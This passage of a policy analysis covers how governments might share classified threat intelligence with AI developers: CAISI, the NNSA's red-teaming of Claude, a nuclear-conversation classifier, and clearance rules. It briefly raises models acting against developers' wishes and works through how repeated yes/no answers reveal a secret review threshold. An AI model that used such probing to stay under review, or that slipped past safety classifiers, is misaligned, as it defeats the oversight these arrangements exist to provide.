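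CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that agencies can't share some intelligence because it would reveal their sources or methods. For example, a report on a gang's plans may contain something that only three people knew, which would help the gang work out who had informed on it. Intelligence about weapons and weaknesses is kept secret because the content itself is dangerous. A description of the hardest step in making a nerve agent would help a terrorist wherever it came from, so removing details of the source wouldn't make it safe to publish.

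Intelligence about attackers also goes out of date faster than intelligence about weapons. A gang can change its plans in a week, while some facts about nuclear weapons have been secret since the 1940s. A developer might manage with occasional briefings on weapons, but it would need regular contact with an agency to keep up with attackers.

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies and sets priorities for what they collect. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, the FBI to the Justice Department and the nuclear laboratories to the Energy Department, so a developer that wanted all four types of intelligence would have to deal with several departments. In Britain, GCHQ intercepts communications, and MI5 works against spies and terrorists inside the country. The NCSC is part of GCHQ but advises companies openly, so private firms can approach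 it more easily.

### CAISI and UK AISI as intermediaries

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can act as intermediaries, so developers don't have to approach each agency separately.

Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024. CAISI can evaluate models before release and research their abilities and security risks, and developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Microsoft also agreed to build shared datasets and testing methods with government scientists and signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

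As Reuters describes them, these agreements give the government access to models but don't promise developers any intelligence in return. Developers may still learn something from the tests. If officials spend a week on one laboratory technique, the company's engineers may guess that somebody in government is worried about it.

In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a taskforce to link it to the security agencies, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Its first members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. A taskforce like this lets people who have read classified reports help choose the tests, while the developer sees only the tests or their results.

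UK AISI is part of Britain's science ministry rather than an intelligence agency. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and build on the NCSC's expertise. This gives it partners for three of the four types of secret, and intentions are the least well covered.

### What remains of the 2024 arrangement

President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) formally expanded the role of CAISI's predecessor, making the institute the industry's main contact in government. A White House fact sheet, preserved by The American Presidency Project, promised the institute better ways of working with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy Departments. The memorandum also directed agencies to give developers timely information about cyberattacks and foreign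 spies.

The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, however, that the institute's own tests were to remain unclassified. The NSA was to develop classified tests of cyber ability. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks and report on them to the president every year, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The institute therefore did little of the secret work itself, and connected companies with the agencies that did it.

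On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds the associated guidance. The new memorandum directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the DNI and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partners may share threat intelligence, test systems together and cooperate on vetting staff. The public text mentions neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department, but it provides for a classified annex.

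These partnerships are meant to protect American AI from attack. The memorandum names malicious "distillation" as one danger, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An agency could use a partnership to warn a developer that a group was trying to steal its weights. But the memorandum doesn't direct anyone to tell developers which terrorists want help with a pathogen, so it does less for threat models of misuse.

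A company's other dealings with the government could also affect what it learns. The memorandum generally requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence. In May, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of its AI. Any intelligence that a company in that position received under a contract might depend on one of these temporary exceptions.

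CAISI still has agreements with developers and connections to other departments. CSET describes tests by CAISI and the national laboratories that use classified data to measure chemical and biological risks, building on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy Departments. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. These arrangements are useful but depend on the departments remaining willing to cooperate.

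CAISI is also short of resources. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that CAISI concentrates the government's technical expertise on frontier AI but lacks the legal authority and money for its mission. Rosen and Covino recommend that Congress provide at least $84 million a year. They also want the Energy Department to buy computing for the government's own safety and security research, and they want CAISI to run joint evaluations and exchange staff with UK AISI. Stein and colleagues' rough estimate of hundreds of staff suggests that the gap could be large.

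Rosen and Covino add that CAISI's agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. A developer may keep its most capable model for internal use, and that model could still be stolen or act against the developer's wishes.

To test a model on classified data, CAISI needs computers and rooms approved for that data and staff who can lawfully use them, so more money for ordinary computers wouldn't be enough. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that existing bodies can't provide the approved computers, rooms and staff at a high enough classification level. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

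### A hub under the Director of National Intelligence

Rosen and Covino propose making the DNI's office the "federal fusion point for AI risk information". They wrote their memo while the White House was considering its response to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its cyber abilities.

The DNI's office would collect classified intelligence about threats, and CAISI would gather company reports and the results of outside tests. The DNI's office would then combine the two and send warnings to CISA and other agencies that defend networks. It would also set up channels at suitable classification levels for federal agencies' chief AI officers and for industry.

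The office would work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director on a list of warning signs that AI systems were approaching dangerous levels of ability. Officials would agree in advance how to respond to each sign, for example by tightening export controls. The office would also track foreign countries' computing, models, research and skilled staff. Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and this tracking would show whether that gap was closing.

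The proposal has the advantage of using an existing office that receives intelligence from across the government. But it is better suited to warning defenders than to helping developers write threat models. CISA can learn what to fix from a warning about a software flaw, while developers need more general and less time-sensitive information, such as which attackers lack biologists and which have plenty.

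### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman would give developers a larger role. She argues that they need real intelligence to design safeguards, and that agencies need to know how dangerous users behave on the companies' systems. Her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would bring both kinds of evidence into one secure organisation.

Companies would report patterns of suspicious use, dangerous prompts and answers, test results and signs of foreign targeting, but withhold proprietary information and identifiable user logs. Cleared analysts would combine these reports with classified intelligence, write joint risk assessments and run classified tests of models. They would then produce versions at lower classification levels for people who couldn't see the originals.

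Suppose a few customers at each of two AI companies ask odd questions about growing the same pathogen, and the CIA has an unconfirmed report about a laboratory working on it. Each piece of evidence might be too weak to act on alone. An analyst who saw all three could notice the connection, and the companies could then add that attacker to their threat models.

Hersman would start with biology because it has no established equivalent to the channels cyber defenders use to exchange unclassified warnings. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Classified intelligence could help most in assessing that ability, since an agency may know what stopped earlier weapons programmes.

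To set up the centre, officials and companies would first agree on how to govern it. They would then choose an agency to house it, provide a minimum of secure equipment and speed up clearances for essential staff. Finally, they would rehearse both daily work and a crisis, and fix any problems before expanding to other threats.

| | The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's hub | Hersman's centre |
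|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | The DNI's office, working with CAISI | A new body with no chosen home, under joint government and company governance |
| What companies would provide | Risk reports, through CAISI | Patterns of suspicious use, dangerous prompts and answers, and test results |
| What companies would receive | Threat warnings at suitable levels of secrecy | Joint risk assessments and less secret versions of intelligence |
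| First priority | Fast warnings for cyber defenders | Biological threats, then other weapons |
| Main difficulty | Developers may get little that helps them write threat models | It needs new staff, facilities and legal protections |

### Objections to the hubs

A developer might worry that a report about misuse would become evidence against it. Hersman therefore wants rules that prevent officials from using shared data to punish companies, and protection from liability for companies that report in good faith. But if the centre learned that a developer had ignored for six months an obvious attempt to make a weapon, a strict version of these rules would keep that from the officials who enforce the law. A reasonable compromise would protect the report itself but let investigators obtain the same facts through their ordinary powers.

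Export controls are a more immediate problem, because a company that discovers its model can explain something about a weapon may break the law by telling the wrong person. Hersman argues that this makes it safer for companies to say nothing. A formal centre could clarify who is allowed to receive such findings, though Congress might still have to change the law. Antitrust regulators may also object when competitors pool information. Hersman suggests combining anonymised data inside the centre so that companies never exchange it directly.

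The government may not need another organisation. CSET suggests expanding the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an existing CISA programme, and using the Frontier Model Forum as a point of contact between developers and national security agencies. That would be cheaper and faster than creating a new body. It could work well for unclassified warnings, but a developer's staff would still need somewhere to read a Top Secret report.

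Hersman wants companies to help run the centre so that information flows in both directions, but she doesn't address the risk that they could influence its judgment of threats. The nuclear industry's comments seem to have affected how the NRC's staff judged the threat in 2003, even though nuclear companies had no seat on the Commission. AI companies could reasonably help decide what the centre shares and how fast, but they should not vote on its assessments of attackers.

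The two proposals are compatible. Hersman models her proposed centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts from different agencies and is part of the DNI's office. The government could put her centre in that office too and keep CAISI as the developers' usual contact. She hoped officials would include the centre in the partnerships that Trump's June memorandum required within 120 days. That period ended on 3 October 2026, and the next day Trump gave the DNI a much broader job.

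### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. It coordinates federal AI policy and will recommend how to oversee the technology. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that it will have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter names three vice chairs. The force's report to Trump must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

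Each vice chair leads a committee, Clayton said in an interview summarised in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, leads the committee on reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a separate group on the White House Accord.

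The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. David Sacks, whose objections reportedly delayed the June executive order, will lead the study. It covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", according to Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). A national set of threat models would need to cover similar subjects. How useful the study is to developers will depend on whether the people writing it can read classified intelligence, and on how much of the result they can publish.

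Semafor reports that adoption of the charter at that meeting started the 120-day period, which would put the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A future president could abandon its recommendations as easily as Trump replaced Biden's memorandum.

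The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. It is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force and includes representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could bring the FBI's knowledge of spies and criminals into the Super Intelligence Force's work, though the task force's stated purpose is mainly to coordinate law enforcement.

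At the meeting with signatories of the accord on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA reported that officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A developer can learn the government's conclusion from this one-sentence public assessment, but cannot use it to judge whether the conclusion would still hold for its next model.

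The force has been more specific about what it wants from companies. Michael's committee will develop ways for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Those warnings could improve the government's threat models, but they don't give developers the intelligence Hersman thinks they need.

### Can one official supply intelligence and lead policy?

Clayton now oversees the agencies that assess threats and chairs the group that recommends how to respond to them. In *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, DiMolfetta (2026) notes that the job puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

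The arrangement has practical advantages. If the force can't tell whether a foreign state is using American models for weapons research, Clayton can ask the agencies to look into it. He is also well placed to press them to release a summary to developers. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, so he doesn't enforce the rules himself.

Policy could bias the intelligence. An analyst may hesitate to report that the evidence for a threat is weak after the director has publicly called for action against it. Analysts could also feel pressure to understate a serious threat if the White House wanted to avoid regulation, because the threat would make that harder to defend. Zelikow and colleagues wanted to keep threat evaluation separate from regulation for reasons like these.

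Developers have a different reason to be wary, because a company that reports misuse may expect an investigation instead of a useful briefing. On 17 October, Clayton said that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). He was discussing incidents that included 20 incomplete visa applications submitted by Anthropic's AI agents during tests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders had already warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

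Some pressure is probably necessary, because a purely voluntary system is likely to miss the incidents that embarrass companies most. But mandatory reporting works best for events that a law can define, such as a break-in. It is harder to require a company to report an engineer's suspicion about a strange pattern of questions, and the company is more likely to share that suspicion with someone who isn't also considering how to punish it.

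While the task force is temporary, Clayton could reduce the conflict without giving up either job. The agencies could write their assessments, including how confident they are, before the committees discuss remedies. A cleared reviewer outside his office could then compare those assessments with the final recommendations. GAO made the same kind of comparison when it reviewed the NRC. If the task force becomes permanent, a different official should lead it, because a DNI who has spent years defending a policy would have a strong reason to play down intelligence that undermined it.

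## Ways to pass secret information into a threat model

An agency that decides to help an AI developer still has to get its knowledge into the developer's threat model without revealing too much. It can brief a few cleared employees, write a sanitised summary, comment on the developer's draft, build a test or filter based on the secret, or question the AI model inside a classified facility. Nuclear plants must plan for the attackers their regulator describes, but AI developers have no such requirement, so all five routes depend on cooperation.

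The more an agency reveals, the fewer people at the company can usually hear it.

### Briefings and summaries

In a briefing, intelligence officers tell a few cleared employees what they know, usually in a room approved for secret conversations. The employees can ask questions, which they can't do with a document. For example, if they say they are worried about how much time their model would save a gang, an officer can reply that the gang has plenty of time but lacks an engineer.

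After the briefing, the employees can't explain the change in an ordinary threat model, because a passage that paraphrases a Secret report becomes Secret too. They may only be able to ask colleagues to test the AI model on pump controllers. The colleagues can't tell whether the request comes from an intercepted message or a hunch, and they have no evidence to dispute it with. The briefed employees may not know much more about where the information came from, and they may remember a striking story about one gang better than a warning that its source was unreliable.

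A sanitised summary can reach many more people. Officials remove names, dates, sources and methods until they can release the rest at a lower classification level or with no classification. Engineers can then quote the summary and argue about it.

However, a threat model often needs the details that officials remove. "Some criminal groups lack knowledge of industrial equipment" could describe one group or ten. In the water-utility example, each group the AI system newly enabled added $1 million to the expected yearly loss, so a developer that took "some" to mean one could underestimate the harm tenfold. Removing the source also makes it harder to judge how far to trust the claim.

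If even a summary would expose a source, an agency can describe its defences instead. CSET points out that agencies have long run facilities at different levels of cybersecurity and can share what they have learned. A developer could copy an agency's protections for its own files without learning which spies they are meant to stop. This would help most against the theft of model weights, but it would do little for a threat model of misuse, because protecting files is different from spotting a customer who wants help with a nerve agent.

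### Comments on the developer's draft

An agency can also comment on a draft that the developer has written from public sources, so that the agency only has to correct what the developer already believes.

British financial regulators use draft review in CBEST, a scheme in which hired specialists attack a bank's live systems to test how well it copes. CBEST was launched to combine the best threat intelligence "from government and elsewhere" and tailor it to each firm, according to ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*.

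The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2022) divides each test of a bank's security into four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. The bank first agrees the scope with its regulator and hires the specialists. A private intelligence company then writes a report on who might attack the bank and how, with scenarios for the test. A validation step follows before the threat intelligence phase ends. Penetration testers then carry out the scenarios, and the bank fixes the weaknesses they find.

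The NCSC can therefore comment on the draft's account of the attackers and their methods, for example by pointing out that a technique is out of date, without having to write the scenario itself. The regulator follows the exercise from scoping to repairs, so it can compare the threat the bank prepared for with how the bank performed. Official review also guards against a conflict of interest, since the bank pays the company that decides how dangerous the bank's attackers are.

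Some useful comments contain no secrets. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) recommends simulating insiders with extensive access and attacks through suppliers, because a firm may have concentrated its defences at the edge of its network. A reviewer could ask a bank to add a disloyal administrator to its scenario without revealing whether anyone knew of a real one.

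The main difficulty for a threat model's author is interpreting a reviewer's silence. A reviewer who leaves a paragraph alone may agree with it, know nothing about it, or know that it is wrong but be unable to comment without exposing a source. A company that treats silence as approval could become more confident in a mistake than it was before the review. An agency could mark every paragraph "no objection", "reconsider" or "cannot comment", but it would have to use "cannot comment" on some harmless paragraphs as well, or the label would hint at which paragraphs touch on secret information.

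CBEST has two advantages that an AI version would lack. First, a bank can discover some errors in its scenario when the testers attack its systems, while an AI developer's threat model mostly describes attacks on other organisations. Second, CBEST covers so many firms that officials can say a lot about the industry without identifying any one firm's weaknesses. For example, the Bank of England (2025) combined findings from banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms in one report, with a contribution from the NCSC. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess which company a finding came from.

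### Testing inside a classified facility

Officials can't safely ask a model some questions on a company's ordinary computers. Asking how to solve a particular problem in weapon design may reveal that the problem matters, and the company's logs would record the question. If the model is brought into a classified facility, officials can ask such questions there, compare the answers with secret data, and release only an approved account of the results.

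In 2024, Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) test its models in this way. NNSA staff began to "red team" Claude 3 Sonnet in April, meaning that they tried to make it fail or give dangerous help, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and others so that they could run their own tests.

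The company itself learns little. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it does not run nuclear or radiological evaluations itself. It relies on NNSA, which protects nuclear secrets by sharing "only high-level metrics and guidance."

Suppose NNSA reports that a new model gave less dangerous help than the last one. Anthropic might not be able to tell whether the model knows less, refuses more often or faced easier questions. It also might not know which step of making a weapon the model came closest to helping with. NNSA is probably right to withhold that detail, but Anthropic then relies on a conclusion it can't check.

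The result may also be out of date when it arrives, because a developer can replace a model within months. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the agency could no longer keep up with procurement cycles of five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He spoke as NNSA announced that it had authorised its first cloud environment for a type of classified data unique to its work, which may make new models easier to use there. Even a timely test may be short. CAISI had one week to test whether Opus 4.6 could help biology experts in a national security context, while a real attacker could keep trying for months.

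People can also distort a result as they repeat it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's model Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He said the information came from the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*).

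In the official's version, an attacker might still need someone to turn a weakness into a working attack. A developer that relied on Warner's version would leave out that obstacle and overestimate the danger. The NSA declined to comment, and outsiders can't check the records to see who was right.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that its work with NNSA had produced a classifier it could use outside the secure facility. The classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones. A list of banned terms would work badly because a physics student and a weapons designer may use many of the same words.

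Anthropic says it and NNSA built the classifier without exchanging their most sensitive information. After a year of red teaming, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could access. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from NNSA to generate test cases. It sent the classifier's results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

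The test cases were synthetic, so Anthropic did not have to show its customers' conversations to the government. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300. The classifier labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagging none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first reported the other 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, then corrected the story to say they were harmful conversations it had missed.

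The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many harmless prompts were in the test. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons queries and made no other errors. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been weapons queries. In a set of 300, that leaves around 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, because 0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05. Zero false positives is a good result, but the test was too small to show that false positives would be very rare.

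Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work if real threats are rare. Suppose ten out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag nine or ten of the dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. During events in the Middle East that drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. Those prompts were a fairer test than the ones used during development, but a spy would probably try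 harder to sound like a student. Anthropic's announcement gave no detection or false-positive rate for real traffic.

Another reason for doubt is that NNSA was involved in both the design and the testing. If its list left out a danger, the classifier and the test could both miss it. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar criticism of the NSA's several roles under the June 2026 order. The problem is less severe for the classifier because Anthropic can examine real conversations and find some mistakes itself, though it can see false alarms much more easily than missed threats.

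The classifier doesn't complete Anthropic's nuclear threat model either. A subject might be on NNSA's list because foreign weapons programmes struggle with it, or just because the government keeps everything about it secret. In the first case but not the second, the indicator gives a developer some information about the obstacle its model could remove. The developer may not be able to tell which case applies.

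The arrangement also depends on the company's relations with the government. In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Without NNSA, Anthropic could keep running a classifier it had already built, but it would have nobody to update the indicators from secret information and no tests of its own for nuclear risk.

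### The water-utility example by each route

In the table below, an agency has secretly learned that the criminal gang from the water-utility example gave up on an earlier attack because none of its six members understood the pump controls. The developer's draft wrongly assumes that the gang was short of time. All details are invented.

| Route | What crosses the boundary | What the developer still doesn't know | How it could mislead |
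|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing cleared staff | Two employees hear why the gang gave up | How the agency found out; other staff don't hear the reason | The employees plan around this gang and forget about others |
| Sanitised summary | "Some criminal groups lack knowledge of industrial equipment" | Which groups, how many, and how good the evidence is | The developer assumes there is only one such group |
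| Review of the draft | The draft goes in; "reconsider the obstacle" comes back | What the real obstacle is | The developer guesses money, and takes silence about the rest as approval |
| Government-built test or filter | Forty questions about pump controllers, or a filter that flags similar questions | Why the agency chose those questions, and who might ask them | The model does badly on these controllers but could explain another make |
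| Testing in a classified facility | The model goes in; "gives significant help with one step" comes back | Which step, and which attackers need help with it | The developer restricts help with writing malware, which the gang didn't need |

A briefing corrects the threat model most fully but may be hard to use. The filter could stop the gang even if nobody at the company knew the gang existed, but only while the gang used that developer's service. Combining routes would probably work better than using any one alone. For example, the agency could brief two employees and also provide the forty questions, so that engineers who couldn't be told the reason would at least have something to test.

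### How answers leak secrets

An agency can reveal a secret without ever stating it if it answers enough questions about it. Suppose it rates models on a scale from 1 to 100 and keeps secret the level at which a model becomes "covered". A developer knows how its models score on this scale, can make versions at any level, and learns only whether each one is covered. It can find the threshold by submitting a version near the middle of the remaining range each time. In this example, the secret threshold is 62:

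| Level of the version submitted | Covered? | Where the threshold could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 51 to 100 |
| 75 | Yes | 51 to 75 |
| 63 | Yes | 51 to 63 |
| 57 | No | 58 to 63 |
| 60 | No | 61 to 63 |
| 62 | Yes | 61 to 62 |
| 61 | No | 62 |

Each yes-or-no answer roughly halves the range of possible thresholds. Seven answers are enough to distinguish 100 levels, because they have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, while six have only 2⁶ = 64. More detailed answers reveal the threshold faster. If officials told the developer that its first version was 12 levels short, the developer would know the threshold at once.

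A real developer would find it harder to locate the threshold, because it probably wouldn't know the agency's scale, its tests would contain random errors, and the threshold might combine several abilities. But the answers about its ordinary releases would gradually narrow the range even if it wasn't trying to find the threshold.

NNSA gave more than 300 similar answers when it checked the nuclear classifier. Most of them probably revealed little, because Anthropic already had the list of indicators and could predict most of the labels. NNSA would have revealed more when it disagreed with a label, because Anthropic could then work out where NNSA drew the line.

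A public filter can leak in the same way. If a model refused every question that matched a secret indicator, a foreign weapons programme could try different wordings and learn which subjects worried the government. Flagging conversations without telling the user reveals less, although a user whose account is then closed also learns something.

### What it costs to limit the answers

The simplest protection is to answer fewer questions. If officials had stopped after three answers in the example above, the developer would have known only that the threshold was between 51 and 63. To be sure of staying below it, the developer would have had to hold its model at level 50, although it could have gone up to 61. Some of those 11 lost levels of ability might have been useful for defending networks. The developer could instead have planned for a review that might have turned out to be unnecessary,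 and its customers might have waited longer for the model.

Companies could also easily get around a per-company limit by sharing their answers. Five developers with three answers each would have 15 between them, more than twice the number needed.

Officials could instead slow the answers down. At 30 days each, seven answers would take 210 days, and the agency might have changed the threshold by then. But an honest developer that had fixed a problem would also wait a month to find out whether the fix had worked. It might have to either release the model without an answer or leave a safer version unused.

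The agency could also make its answers coarser by dividing the scale into ten bands of ten levels and treating every model in the threshold's band as covered. Four answers would be enough to identify the band, since 2⁴ = 16, but further answers would not reveal the exact level. With the threshold at 62, this would cover only one extra level, 61. If the threshold were 70, models at the nine levels below it would face a review they didn't need. Rounding upwards would spare those models but let some dangerous ones avoid review.

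Coarse answers can also make safeguards worse. A developer that knows only that its model is "too capable" may restrict every question about industrial equipment, including those from water company engineers, or restrict the wrong subject and leave the dangerous help available. An agency could avoid some of this by giving the full result to two or three cleared employees at the developer and only a list of repairs to their colleagues, so that it has to trust only a few people with the reason for the repairs.

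## Who is allowed to see threat data

Before an agency can share classified intelligence with two or three employees of an AI developer, those employees need permission to see it. In the United States, that permission depends on their employer as well as on them. A biologist who wants to read the CIA's reports on foreign weapons programmes can't get a security clearance on her own initiative, even if her record is spotless.

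### How a company's employees get access

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) contains the main rules for companies. They require the employee to have a clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, and the employer to have its own clearance, usually called a facility clearance.

Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can get a clearance only if an agency or an already cleared company sponsors it and the access meets a legitimate government need. A developer that wants classified intelligence only to improve its own threat model therefore has to persuade an agency that the government needs the improvement too. The company must also be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager and the employees in charge of security and insider threats must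 be eligible for access too.

The rules cover research agreements, licences and grants as well as contracts, so the sponsor doesn't have to buy anything. An agreement to test a model with a government laboratory could be enough. An agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrow purpose if it explains why the need is compelling and accepts the risk. That might suit a developer that wants a single set of briefings on biological weapons.

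A company with a facility clearance still needs separate government approval to store secret documents. Until it has that approval, its employees may have to visit a government building to read a report, and they can't look up a detail while revising the threat model at their desks.

Agencies can also give individuals access outside this programme. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, can clear people at private companies to share classified information about cyber threats with critical infrastructure operators. It then takes on much of the work that a company's own security officer would do. This could help a small developer if the department were willing to count AI as critical infrastructure.

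### How long clearances take

The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that company employees wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret clearance. The figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates most applicants. If a developer had started the process on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order on covered frontier models, an employee with an average wait would get a Top Secret clearance on 31 January 2027.

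The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times, 60 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret. But these cover only the investigation, not the paperwork before it or the decision after it, and they count only the fastest 90% of cases. ClearanceJobs' figures include the slow cases and put the average Top Secret investigation at 97 days. If both averages covered the same people, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days, since (97 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ 0.1 = 430. The groups aren't exactly the same, but the gap suggests that a few difficult cases take far longer than the rest. An engineer who has lived in several countries could easily be one of them.

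DCSA's queue of pending investigations has also grown, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

A developer can save time by starting the clearance process before a new employee's first day, or by asking for temporary access, which normally lasts up to a year. The fastest option is to hire someone who already has a clearance, since agencies generally accept an earlier investigation. Many of those people used to work for the agencies or their contractors, so they will understand a briefing quickly, but they may share the agencies' assumptions that the developer's experts were supposed to question.

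### Foreign staff

"Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance," according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. A foreign employee can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, which covers one project, goes no higher than Secret, and ends with the project. The employee must have rare skills that the government urgently needs, and there must be no suitable American readily available.

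Even this exception wouldn't help much with a threat model, because the authorisation doesn't cover intelligence information. Suppose a developer's best virologist is Canadian, and the CIA has a report on why a foreign weapons programme keeps failing to grow a pathogen. She may be the only person at the company who could tell whether the developer's AI model would solve that problem. A Limited Access Authorization wouldn't let her read the report, although an American colleague who knew much less biology could be cleared to read it.

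The American could ask her general questions about growing pathogens, but he could not reveal which answer mattered. The agency would probably do better to write test questions that she could see, or to declassify the scientific problem without saying who has it. Her obstacle is citizenship, since a naturalised American can get a clearance in the usual way.

Offices abroad have a similar problem. A company must be in the United States to get a US facility clearance, so Google DeepMind's researchers in London would have to rely on British vetting and on whatever intelligence the US government had agreed to share with Britain.

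### Foreign investors

Investors from abroad can also affect what a developer's American employees may read. A company is under "foreign ownership, control, or influence" if a foreign interest could use its power over the company to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. The government must then treat the company as ineligible for access under eCFR's rules until it has put protective measures in place. The measures depend on how much power the investor has:

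| Foreign investor's position | Typical arrangement | Effect on access to secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no other right to a seat | The board certifies that the investor won't get access, and repeats this every year | Possibly none |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared American as an outside director | None |
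| Control of the company, with a minority of board seats | A special security agreement | The most sensitive categories may need a separate finding that access serves the national interest |
| Ownership, but with its votes handed to cleared Americans | A voting trust or proxy agreement | None |

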